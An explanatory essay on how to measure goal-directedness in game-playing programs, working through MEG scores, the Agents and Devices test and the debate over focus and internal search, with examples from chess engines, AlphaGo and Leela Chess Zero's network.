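Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at around 30. Nobody seems to have published MEG scores for a chess engine, but the score for a single move is easy to calculate if we treat moves that lead to the same result under best play as equally good.

Suppose one of the 30 moves wins and the other 29 draw. A player who always finds the winning move is fully predictable at infinite β and scores ln 30, or about 3.40. For a player who finds it 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting policy gives the winning move a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 29, about 0.0034 each. The accuracy is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.0034 = −0.66, and subtracting ln(1/30) gives a score of about 2.74. The score is the same whether the player's errors are spread out or always the same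 wrong move, because the policy gives equal probability to moves that lead to the same result.

Now suppose that 25 of the 30 moves win. A perfect player picks one of them, but an observer who knows only that the player wants to win can't tell which, and has to give each a probability of 1/25. The score is ln(30/25), or about 0.18. In general, if k of n moves are good and the player chooses a good one with probability q, the score is

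q ln(qn/k) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)n/(n − k)),

where a perfect player's second term is zero.

| Good moves out of 30 | Score if the player always chooses a good move | Score if it does so 90% of the time | How often random play chooses a good move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 2.74 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.31 | 17% |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 83% |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 97% |

A strong engine can therefore score low even when it plays well and is trying to win. Once it is a rook ahead, most of its available moves still win, so playing one of them is little evidence that it was trying to. Shannon remarked that for a player of unlimited intellect, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. An engine that outplays its opponent early will spend the rest of the game in positions where most moves win, whereas an engine that barely survives by finding one saving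 move after another will score high.

Data on human players show how much depends on the position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined about 25 million decisions from endgames with at most six pieces, where computers have worked out the result of every move. A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the result that the player could force. Positions with only one sound move and positions with only one blunder were both very common. The players' choices fitted well with a simple model in which any given sound move is c times as likely as any given blunder, with c about 15 for amateurs playing fast games online and about 100 for players in top tournaments. This is effectively a soft-optimal policy, with c in place of the exponential of β.

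With those values, the formula for 30 moves gives the amateur 0.54, the tournament player 2.11 and a perfect player 3.40 when there is one good move. With 25 good moves, they score 0.13, 0.17 and 0.18. The amateur in the hard position thus scores three times as high as the perfect player in the easy one. This is not a flaw if MEG measures the evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues regard it. The scores would mislead only if used to rank players by how much each wants to win.

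The choice of positions also affects comparisons between engines. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the starting state and so spend their time in different states. Two copies of Stockfish that differed only in their first move might therefore score very differently if one opening led to sharp positions and the other to quiet ones. Longer games also allow higher total scores. Forty decisions with 30 options each allow a total of up to 136, and twenty allow half as much, so a tester comparing games should at least divide by the number of moves.

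### Playing to lose

In the last row of the table, where only one move in 30 is a blunder, a player who blunders 10 percent of the time gets a higher MEG score than one who never blunders. Random play would blunder only 3 percent of the time, so this player does worse than chance, and the best-fitting β is negative. The MEG score is higher because the player's moves are more strongly connected to the goal, even though they tend to work against it.

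In any position with only one losing move among 30, a player who always finds it scores ln 30, the same as a player who always finds the only winning move among 30. The scores match because the measure is scale-invariant, even for negative multipliers. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and that nobody loses that reliably by accident. They also suggest a fix, making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random play.

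Chess testers would want the goal-directedness score to have a minus sign when an engine plays against the goal being tested. Suppose an unmodified Stockfish plays a version of chess in which giving checkmate loses. With the opponent's policy held fixed, each game's utility is 1 minus its utility under the ordinary rule, so Stockfish gets the same unsigned score for both goals. A tester who looked only at that score would conclude that Stockfish had adapted perfectly to the reversed rule, when it had in fact ignored the change and was losing.

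### Solved endgames and the rest of chess

All the chess scores so far assumed that the tester knows which moves are good. To score a whole game, the tester must also compute Q for every position that play could reach, working backward from the end, and repeat the calculation for each β. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 \* 10^44*, Tromp bases that estimate on a sample of two million positions, checking whether each could arise in a real game. A computer that processed a billion billion positions per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe for a single pass. MacDermott and colleagues list as limitations that they have run only small experiments and that MEG may be intractable for large problems.

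For endgames with few enough pieces, programmers have worked backward from checkmates and other finished positions to find the result of every position, and stored the results in files called tablebases. The complete set for seven pieces takes more than 18 terabytes, and each additional piece multiplies the size by more than 100, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. In February 2026, the chess site Lichess announced in *Op1* a further 63 tebibytes covering many practical eight-piece positions. In any of these endgames, a tester can look up which moves preserve the result and apply the one-move formula immediately. Scoring a whole endgame also requires the backward calculation, but a laptop can handle this for king and rook against king, which has at most 64³ = 262,144 arrangements of the pieces for each side to move.

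Outside the tablebases, the only practical way to judge a move is with another engine. Anderson and colleagues decided against this because an engine may rate one move higher than another even when both lead to the same result. If the tester used Stockfish's own evaluations as the utilities, Stockfish would nearly always choose the move with the highest value and would score close to the maximum. This would show that Stockfish follows its evaluation, but the tester would need the results of games to determine whether the evaluation tracks winning.

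### Agents and devices

MEG compares pursuing a goal with choosing at random, but a system can do neither, like the program that plays the alphabetically first move. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares pursuing a goal with a stronger alternative. Its method considers two explanations of the same record of inputs and outputs. Either the system is a device, which follows a rule that determines its next output directly from its past inputs and outputs, or it is an agent, which tries to maximize a utility function and occasionally makes errors.

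Each explanation covers many possibilities, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. The device hypothesis is a weighted mixture of rules and the agent hypothesis a weighted mixture of utility functions. In the most general version of the theory, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. This simplicity prior counts against contrived rules and contrived goals alike. The two hypotheses start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule then gives

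P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

The experiments used a grid with walls and four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. An agent was assumed to take a best step toward its balloon except for errors at some unknown rate, and the calculation averaged over all rates. A device was assumed to choose its step based only on the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. These make 24 combinations, and the calculation estimated the system's behavior in each from the record.

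Orseau and colleagues' test classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were even higher, nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction explained the route. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although someone watching might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Random movement was hard to explain either way, and the probability that it came from a device was 92 percent. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another was classified as an agent only after the researchers allowed agents to change goals, because its route looked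 very inefficient for reaching any single balloon.

In chess, the method gives results close to those of MEG. Suppose winning is the only goal considered and a device's rule depends on the complete position. Positions rarely repeat, so the record almost never shows what the device did in the same position before. With 30 possible moves, the device hypothesis therefore gives each one a probability of 1/30. The agent hypothesis gives a perfect move a probability of 1/k when k moves are equally good. Not knowing the error rate in advance adds a small penalty, which multiplies the probability of T perfect moves by 1/(T + 1).

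If a player finds a winning move in each of ten positions, and each position has only one, the odds that it is an agent rather than a device are 30¹⁰/11, or about 50 trillion to one. If each position has 25 winning moves, the odds are 1.2¹⁰/11, or about 0.56, so the player is more likely to be a device. It takes 16 such positions for "agent" to become more likely. Apart from the penalty for the unknown error rate, each move increases the logarithm of the odds by ln 30 in the first case and ln 1.2 in the second, which are the MEG scores given earlier.

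A less crude set of devices would include rules that apply to many positions at once, and the length of the description would then start to matter. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play king and rook against king. It followed explicit rules that forced checkmate in a few moves against any defense. Those rules and the statement that the machine wants to checkmate the king are both short, so the machine is in about the same position as Dennett's thermostat. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

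Stronger players need a much longer rule to describe their moves, but their goal is as short to state as before. Orseau and colleagues say that AlphaGo's policy network strongly invites the intentional stance even without search, because the only other way to describe it than as wanting to win at Go is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. The rule-change test, however, puts a frozen policy network in the same class as a lookup table. The two tests disagree because the rule-change test depends on how the network would behave if the game's rules changed, while the other depends on how briefly an observer can describe its behavior under the current rules.

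Stockfish is more or less a planner that accepts any goal, with one goal built in, and it illustrates a problem with the choice of prior. A planner combined with a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device mixture contains a copy of every agent. Each copy has a longer description because it must include the planner. That extra length stays the same however long the record gets, so under the pure simplicity prior the odds in favor of "agent" have a fixed upper limit.

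Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time as well as description length. The time spent searching millions of positions then counts against a device, while an agent's planning time is not counted. This shifts the comparison so far toward agents that everything may look like one, so they propose to compensate by counting the length of a utility function twice. Their experiments did not need these adjustments because they used a small fixed set of devices and goals, but whether Stockfish is classed as an agent or a device would depend on them.

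In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make precise the objection that every behavior maximizes some utility function. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal, in some environment the system might believe it is in, if and only if the policy is deterministic. They call this, in a sense, "a 'no-go theorem'", because a perfectly rational agent could show any deterministic behavior, and they see it as a challenge that the approach in *Agents and Devices* would have to overcome.

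McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem shows which goals an observer could consistently ascribe but doesn't rank them. They suspect that it would rarely be fruitful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying it believes any other action means failure. The simplicity prior does rank goals, since a goal that spells out every move takes at least as many bits as the list of moves. MEG instead avoids the trivial goals by letting the tester exclude the system's own actions from what a utility function may refer to. If the tester allows references to those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the alphabetical program's. When the goal tested is winning, that program would score about zero in positions with one winning move, because it would find the move about as often as random play.

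### Same policy, same score

MEG is a function of the policy, and the posterior in *Agents and Devices* is a function of the record the policy produces. Neither formula includes how the system chose its moves. Two players with the same policy therefore get the same result, even if one searches and the other reads its moves from a table.

In the tic-tac-toe position with three empty squares, the minimax program and the table program both play the only best move and score ln 3, about 1.10. When the rule is reversed, the minimax program switches to the new best move and again scores 1.10. The table program repeats its old move, which is now one of the two worst, and scores ln(3/2), about 0.41, or −0.41 if the tester uses a minus sign.

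So MEG can distinguish the programs if the tester recomputes it after the change. The programs had the same policy only when the rules were left out of the list of inputs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest work along these lines, since a true goal should still predict behavior after the situation changes, while a spurious one may fit only the original conditions. No refinement of either method will distinguish two programs that would respond identically to every change anyone could make.

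### Lost positions, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard aim most of their criticism of behavioral tests at MEG. Some of it concerns goals that are out of reach, where trying as hard as possible looks the same as wandering about. In three variations on the mouse example, the cheese is missing, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, or a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

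The proof that a system scores zero for anything it cannot influence covers these cases, if the tester has modeled them correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right. In a lost chess position with 30 legal moves, for example, every move loses against best play, so a grandmaster, a beginner and a random-move program all score ln(30/30) = 0. A tester can leave such positions out, as Anderson and colleagues did because no one can blunder in them. A related proposal, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), compares a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow.

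The score can change greatly depending on how narrowly the tester describes the goal, a problem that Rajcic and Søgaard illustrated with a tennis match. Suppose that 25 of a player's 30 possible moves are winning and one of those 25 is checkmate. Playing the checkmate scores 0.18 for the goal of winning and 3.40 for the goal of winning on this move. The search for an unknown goal in CliffWorld favored narrower goals for the same reason.

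Testing more positions can help distinguish the goal of winning from the narrower goal of winning by the quickest mate. A player who wants only to win will sometimes pass up a quick mate for a slower win, and each time it does, the narrower goal predicts its moves less well. Stockfish gives a higher score to a nearer mate, so the narrower goal would describe it better in positions where it finds one. More positions can't distinguish goals that call for the same moves in every position tested, such as winning and winning only when the game is played on a computer. Unless a tester also runs games off a computer, the record won't show whether the engine's goal depends on that condition.

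Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining objection concerns a second mouse. If both mice choose at the same time and each choice depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the tester can no longer break the probabilities down into one factor per variable. Game theorists handle such cases by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

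A chess opponent is a second agent of this kind, but the diagram has no loops because the players take turns. Shannon noted that because chess has perfect information and no element of chance, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under best play. Minimax finds that value without guessing what the opponent believes. The remaining obstacle is the size of the game, which would still be an obstacle if the opponent were a machine that moved at random.

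The other option is to hold a particular opponent's policy fixed, which makes the opponent part of the environment. A reply drawn from that policy follows each of the engine's moves, just as wind sometimes follows a step in CliffWorld. MEG then applies without modification. If the engine is playing against itself, the tester can freeze a copy to serve as the opponent.

This works, but it makes the score depend on the opponent. Suppose an engine can choose between a certain draw and a trap that a perfect opponent would refute and win, but that a particular weak opponent falls for and loses to 70 percent of the time. The draw is worth ½ against either opponent, while the trap is worth 0 against the perfect one and 0.7 on average against the weak one, so the draw is the better choice only against the perfect opponent. An engine that assumes the best reply, as minimax does, takes the draw in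 both cases. It therefore scores ln 2, or 0.69, against the perfect opponent and, with the sign included, −0.69 against the weak one.

The engine made the same move for the same reason both times. The negative score comes from assuming it had information about the opponent that it lacked or could not use. A tester can avoid this by assuming best play from both sides, which measures the engine against the game as minimax defines it, or by using an opponent strong enough that its departures from best play seldom matter. Neither method would work for an opponent that learns between games, as people do, because its policy changes in response to the engine's while the tester is computing the score.

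## AlphaGo with and without its search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports two matches between AlphaGo Zero and earlier programs. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After longer training with a larger network, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

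AlphaGo therefore did not play optimally, provided that it lost at least once with each color. Under the rules used, a game of Go always has a winner, so one color can force a win from the empty board. A perfect player would never lose with that color. One loss would not prove that AlphaGo made a mistake, because even a perfect player may lose with the other color.

### Losing while trying to win

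If a system has the goal of winning only when its policy is optimal for winning, then AlphaGo doesn't have that goal, and AlphaGo Zero almost certainly doesn't either. Hardly any programs in this field meet this definition except the minimax tic-tac-toe player and engines that look up their endgame moves in a tablebase. Every system counts as goal-directed if it only has to maximize *some* utility function, but almost none do if we specify the function and still require the maximum.

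Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, raised the problem using AlphaZero as the stronger opponent. He accepted Dennett's criterion but objected to the further prediction that the system will succeed. AlphaGo will lose to AlphaZero, but an observer who assumes AlphaGo is trying to win can still predict that it will defend its threatened stones.

His alternative, which he called focus, is meant to measure how much a system is trying to reach a goal, however well it does. The calculation has four steps:

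1. Describe the goal as a set of states, such as all finished games that the system has won. Give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with that reward, including half-trained ones from the middle of a training run.
3. Choose a distance between policies. If both always pick a definite action, the distance can be the number of situations in which they pick different ones.
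4. Measure the distance from the system's policy to the nearest policy in the collection. The smaller it is, the greater the focus.

Focus distinguishes the mistakes a learner makes on the way to the goal from other mistakes. For example, suppose a game has four positions with two moves in each, left and right, and left is always better. A learner starts out playing right everywhere, and training corrects position 1, then 2, then 3, then 4. Player A plays left only in positions 1 and 2, and player B plays left only in positions 2 and 4. Both choose the better move in half the positions, but A's policy is identical to the learner's halfway through training, so A has the highest possible focus. B's policy differs from every policy the learner had in at least two positions, so its focus is lower.

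The example also shows a weakness, because a learner that corrected positions 2 and 4 first would have passed through B's policy. Allowing more learning methods and starting points adds more policies to the collection. If training can start from the policy under test and stop at once, every system has maximal focus on every goal. Shimi therefore wanted a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state at least once. Joe Collman replied that a program that had visited every state in Go would already be extremely capable, so the weak players Shimi wanted to include would be excluded. If the program used a network, a single update could shift its estimates for many states, and the condition would be too easy to meet. Shimi dropped the condition without finding a replacement.

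### Unknown fruit, bananas and distances

Shah agreed that goal-directedness should not depend on full competence, but he considered generalization a key part of it, and the reinforcement learning of the time generalized badly. In its basic form, SARSA, the algorithm Shimi suggested as a standard, keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each state. This form doesn't generalize at all, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

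Requiring the learner to visit every state would remove the need to generalize, but it would also penalize sensible experiments. Shah gave the example of someone who wants to eat sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. Every policy in the collection would already have learned that the fruit is bitter, so tasting it would lower the taster's score for focus on sweet things. Shimi thought the example was "spot on" but added that a few such experiments would not lower the score by much. A Go program is nearly always in the taster's situation, because most of the positions it meets after the opening are new to it.

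Collman was concerned with goals of the form "A or B". A robot that only fetches bananas would count as maximally focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He suggested defining a goal across many environments and scoring the system by the environment where its policy is furthest from a trained policy. The set should include an environment that has no bananas but has a chessboard on which the robot can give mate in one move. A policy trained for "bananas or chess" would give mate there, but the banana robot would not.

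Shimi liked the idea but doubted that it solved the problem, because he believed that focus on a broader goal is always at least as great as focus on a narrower goal it contains. Collman's example seems to refute this. Without bananas in the environment, no policy can earn the reward for fetching them, so training for bananas doesn't favor any policy over another. Training for "bananas or chess" does favor some policies, but the robot doesn't do what that training would teach. Removing the bananas separates two goals that had called for the same actions, much as changing the rules of a game can.

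Alex Flint questioned the distance between policies because flipping the sign of one parameter can make a network's purposeful behavior chaotic, and a programmer can rewrite a whole program without changing what it does. Shimi answered that he was comparing the actions policies choose, not the code or weights behind them, which deals with Flint's examples. But policies that differ in very few actions can still perform very differently. A program that copied AlphaGo in every position except the empty board, where it resigned, would differ from AlphaGo in a single position and lose every game in which it moved first.

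MEG, which came four years later, also compares a system with a family of imperfect players. It defines them by a formula, so the tester need not choose a learning algorithm, but the formula still assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. Another commenter on Shimi's post, xuan, proposed modeling the player as a planner that searches toward its goal until it runs out of computation. Such a player can fall short because its rules of thumb are poor or because it searches too little, which xuan compared to the difference between competence and effort. These two factors are separate in AlphaGo Zero. Its network supplies the rules of thumb, and the effort is the number of rounds of search, which an experimenter can set to zero.

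### Does it matter what is inside?

Soon after proposing focus, Shimi argued that goal-directedness is a property of behavior alone. People in AI safety ask about it because they want to know whether goal-directed systems are more dangerous or more capable than others, and both depend on what a system does. He wanted two systems that would act identically in every possible situation to have the same degree of goal-directedness, even if one was a giant lookup table. He thought a system's code or weights could still help someone work out how goal-directed it is, even though they aren't part of the definition. Nobody can observe a system in every situation, so its code or weights may be the best evidence of what it would do.

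Richard Ngo disagreed, and compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly to predict whether they will hit someone. But angry people often don't hit anyone, and calm people can pretend to be angry, so a purely behavioral definition of anger would leave out much of what we mean by it. Shimi replied that if he only wanted to predict the punch, he would not care about a difference between real and feigned anger that never affected behavior in any situation.

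Ngo compared the complete AlphaGo program with its value network, which can also play Go well on its own. According to Ngo, an observer would have trouble telling from the moves which of the two was playing, but knowing which would help predict play in positions the observer had never seen. He also thought that, in practice, two generally intelligent systems would never behave the same while thinking in quite different ways, so that case should not shape our concepts.

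Shimi's and Ngo's views grew closer as they talked. Shimi came to read Ngo as accepting that behavior is what matters in the end, while holding that nobody can extract the relevant facts from it without assumptions about how the system thinks. About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier writing on the subject confused and credited Ngo's comments with helping him. He still wanted to describe the range of behaviors that goal-directed systems show, and pointed out that even a structural definition would limit how a system can behave. But he accepted that checking whether a given system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure. He wrote that he could still be proven wrong if nobody can describe that range of behaviors precisely.

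Ngo's claims about AlphaGo are open to evidence, because researchers have since measured many game programs with their search switched on and off.

### The same network, two strengths

Elo ratings express playing strength. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76 percent. Silver and colleagues rated several programs in one tournament with five seconds per move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

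| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the same network. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full engine.

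Yet the network is rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. The network should win about 37 percent of games against it. An observer who knew only these two ratings could not tell which player searched. There is also no fixed limit on how well a network can play without search. One answer in the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* cites work by Jones (2021) on how far extra training can replace search during play. One could use that work to estimate how much training a network would need to match AlphaGo Master in a single pass.

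The network does better on focus than on the ratings. It was trained by reinforcement learning to win, so it belongs to Shimi's collection and has maximal focus, which adding a search cannot raise. If a weaker player can have the same goal as a stronger one, the 2,130 points lost by removing the search don't show that the network has less of a goal than the engine.

### A network trained to copy Stockfish

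Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, came close to testing Ngo's belief that identical behavior from different machinery does not occur in practice. They tried to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search in a network that does not search. They took every position from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from a position and a move. The program plays by running the network once for each legal move and picking the move with the highest prediction.

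Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also played the whole solution correctly on 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data, so the network had not memorized the answers. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks and established engines. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings and the Go ratings above.

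| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
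| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The copy is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it should score about 9 percent against that version. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that a larger network alone would close the gap. This supports Ngo, at least for chess, because a serious attempt to get the same behavior from different machinery produced a clearly different player, unlike in the case of the two tic-tac-toe programs.

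The table also supports his view that observers would find it hard to tell from an engine's play whether it is searching. Leela's value network alone is only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search and solves slightly more puzzles.

Some of these players search a little, if the word is used loosely. A program that plays with only a value network searches one move deep by trying each legal move, evaluating the resulting position and picking the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The transformer compares about 30 candidate moves without generating the positions they lead to. Only the policy networks choose a move in a single pass.

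Knowing how the transformer works helps explain some of its strange play. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three but chose a line that took five. Ruoss and colleagues had labeled every forced mate in the training data as a 100 percent chance of winning, whatever its length, so the network's training did not favor the shorter one. The network also had no record of its previous moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another between turns and eventually fail to win. To fix this, they added a check by Stockfish. If the network rates all of its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. The ratings of this "searchless" player therefore partly reflect Stockfish's search in games the player had nearly won.

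Such dithering doesn't show that a program lacks search, because a player that values all wins equally has no reason to hurry, with or without search. Leela searches, and its developers still added an output that predicts how many moves remain, which helps the engine finish endgames. The occasional tactical mistakes that a chess master noticed in the transformer's games may be a better sign of missing search. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that computer opponents punish these mistakes more severely than humans do, which could be one reason the transformer's Lichess rating was only 2299 against other programs.

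### Giving the player more time

A tester who can't tell from the quality of play whether an engine searches might try changing its thinking time. An engine that searches can use extra time to examine more continuations, while a network that picks its move in one pass can't.

Game engines often improve steadily as they search more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) kept a chess network fixed and varied only the number of visits, meaning rounds of MCTS per move. Against the same opponent, the engine scored 32 percent with 200 visits, 54 percent with 400, 58 percent with 600, 66 percent with 1,000 and 75 percent with 1,600. Beyond the lowest settings, it tended to gain about 81 Elo points each time the visits doubled. Its choice of move was also still changing: with 600 visits, it agreed with its own 10,000-visit search in only 72.4 percent of positions.

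In simpler games, more search eventually stops improving play. *AlphaDDA* (2021) varied the number of rounds for AlphaZero-style players and found no significant change in rating beyond about 40 rounds in Connect Four and 200 in Othello. Search without a trained network also levels off, but after more rounds. In Connect Four, *AlphaViT* (2024) found large gains up to 1,600 rounds, none at 3,200 and only about 30 points at 6,400. A player that already finds the best moves, or already beats everyone in the test, cannot show improvement. The minimax tic-tac-toe program cannot benefit from more search at all because it already searches the whole game.

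The opposite error is also possible, because extra computation can help a player that never considers future positions. When the Go engine KataGo plays without search, it runs its network on several of the eight rotated and reflected versions of the board and averages the outputs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that this makes the choice of move more stable. If it also makes the moves slightly better, KataGo's network will play better when given more time, even though it evaluates only the present position. This gain must stop at eight versions, whereas the chess engine was still improving at 1,600 visits. A more elaborate program could improve beyond that limit by holding a series of ever larger networks and using the largest one it had time to run.

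### Plaskett's puzzle

Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem, shows how badly the time test can mislead even when both players search. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and it was named after the grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White seems to be losing but can win by starting with a knight check. White must sacrifice material on the third turn while already behind, and must also promote pawns to pieces weaker than a queen. The original position has a flaw that lets Black escape the checkmate, though White still wins. In a corrected version, the mate is forced and takes 29 moves, counting both sides.

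In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) gave both versions to Stockfish 14 and the corrected one to Leela. At a search depth of 30, Stockfish evaluated the original position as lost for White and didn't have the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, it ranked that move first and gave White a 94 percent chance of winning. According to an earlier version of the paper (Maharaj et al., 2021), the failed search took a little over one minute on an ordinary processor and the successful one took 18 minutes. In the corrected puzzle, Stockfish found the forced mate after about 24 minutes.

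Leela did not find the win after examining 60 million positions. Maharaj and colleagues estimate that they had allowed it 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, based on the ratio of the engines' speeds in a major tournament. Leela spent 92 percent of its search on a different knight move, a capture that loses, and only 0.36 percent on the winning move. Its policy network had given the capture a probability of about 16 percent and the winning move about 7 percent. Once every move looked lost, Leela also favored the one that seemed likely to prolong the game.

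When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela could find the combination very efficiently, but its search hardly explored the first move until the researchers played it.

A tester who watched only the chosen moves would see Stockfish improve with time and Leela fail to, and might conclude that Leela doesn't search. Both engines search, but predicting the difference requires knowing how each divides its effort. Stockfish examines unpromising moves less deeply but returns to them as the overall depth grows. Leela can neglect a move while searching tens of millions of positions if its network rates that move poorly. This supports Ngo's claim that knowledge of a program's thinking helps to predict its play, but only if that knowledge is more detailed than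 "it searches". The support is limited because Maharaj and colleagues explained the results after seeing them, and they tested a single puzzle on versions of the engines that are now old.

### What extra time reveals, and whether a goal requires search

Improvement with more thinking time is evidence of search if the weights stay fixed, the player hasn't mastered the game, and the gains continue over several doublings of that time. The evidence is stronger if the extra time also makes the player switch to the right move in positions like Plaskett's, where that move looks bad until one has followed it a long way. Averaging the network's outputs over rotated boards is unlikely to reveal a sacrifice that the network undervalues in every orientation.

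If a player doesn't improve with more time, that is much weaker evidence about whether it plans. It may already be choosing the best moves, searching in the wrong place, or unable to use the time. Even a program that plays from a single pass through its network may look ahead inside that network, and researchers have found signs of this in Leela. Improvement also doesn't show that a programmer wrote a search. A network that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, benefits from extra thinking steps even though its designers built no search into it.

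If AlphaGo still had a goal when it lost to AlphaGo Zero, then having a goal does not seem to require search. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network chooses moves that lead to wins against strong opponents, and an observer who assumes it is trying to win will predict its games far better than one who assumes it plays at random. If we required search, we would have to say that this network has no goal but that an engine that looks two moves ahead and loses to it every time does.

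Besides making the player stronger, search lets it respond to consequences that training didn't prepare it for, such as those of a new rule. Someone who requires a goal-directed system to adapt in this way will rate the engine as more goal-directed than its network alone. In ordinary Go, the two have the same goal, and the engine is much better at reaching it.

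## Leela Chess Zero and the evidence of look-ahead inside its network

A bot that ran Leela's network without search, choosing each move in a single pass, reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Humans and hand-written programs of that strength work out future moves before choosing their next one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether the network had learned to do something similar within that single pass.

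"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" claims only that Leela's network looks ahead, which is a weaker claim than that it searches. A network looks ahead if it represents a move it may make later and uses that representation to choose its present move. Look-ahead requires only one line of play, whereas search compares several. A network that followed a single promising line, and chose some safe-looking move whenever that line failed, would look ahead without searching.

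### One token for each square

The Leela network in the study is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A transformer that processes text splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates. Leela's network has one token for each of the board's 64 squares, with 768 numbers per token. Researchers can therefore examine or alter the numbers for a single square.

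The network moves information between squares through attention heads, with 24 in each layer and 360 in total. For each square, a head computes a weight for every square on the board and copies information from each according to its weight. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using only the numbers on the source square, where the piece stands, and the target square, where it lands. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. This design led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network would also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

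Leela's developers had trained this network to match the results of searches that used an earlier network. It normally takes the last eight positions as input. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further so that it played equally well from the present position alone, which let them alter a position without inventing earlier positions to go with it.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

To find positions where looking ahead would help, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation at least three moves long. A move here is one turn by one player, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

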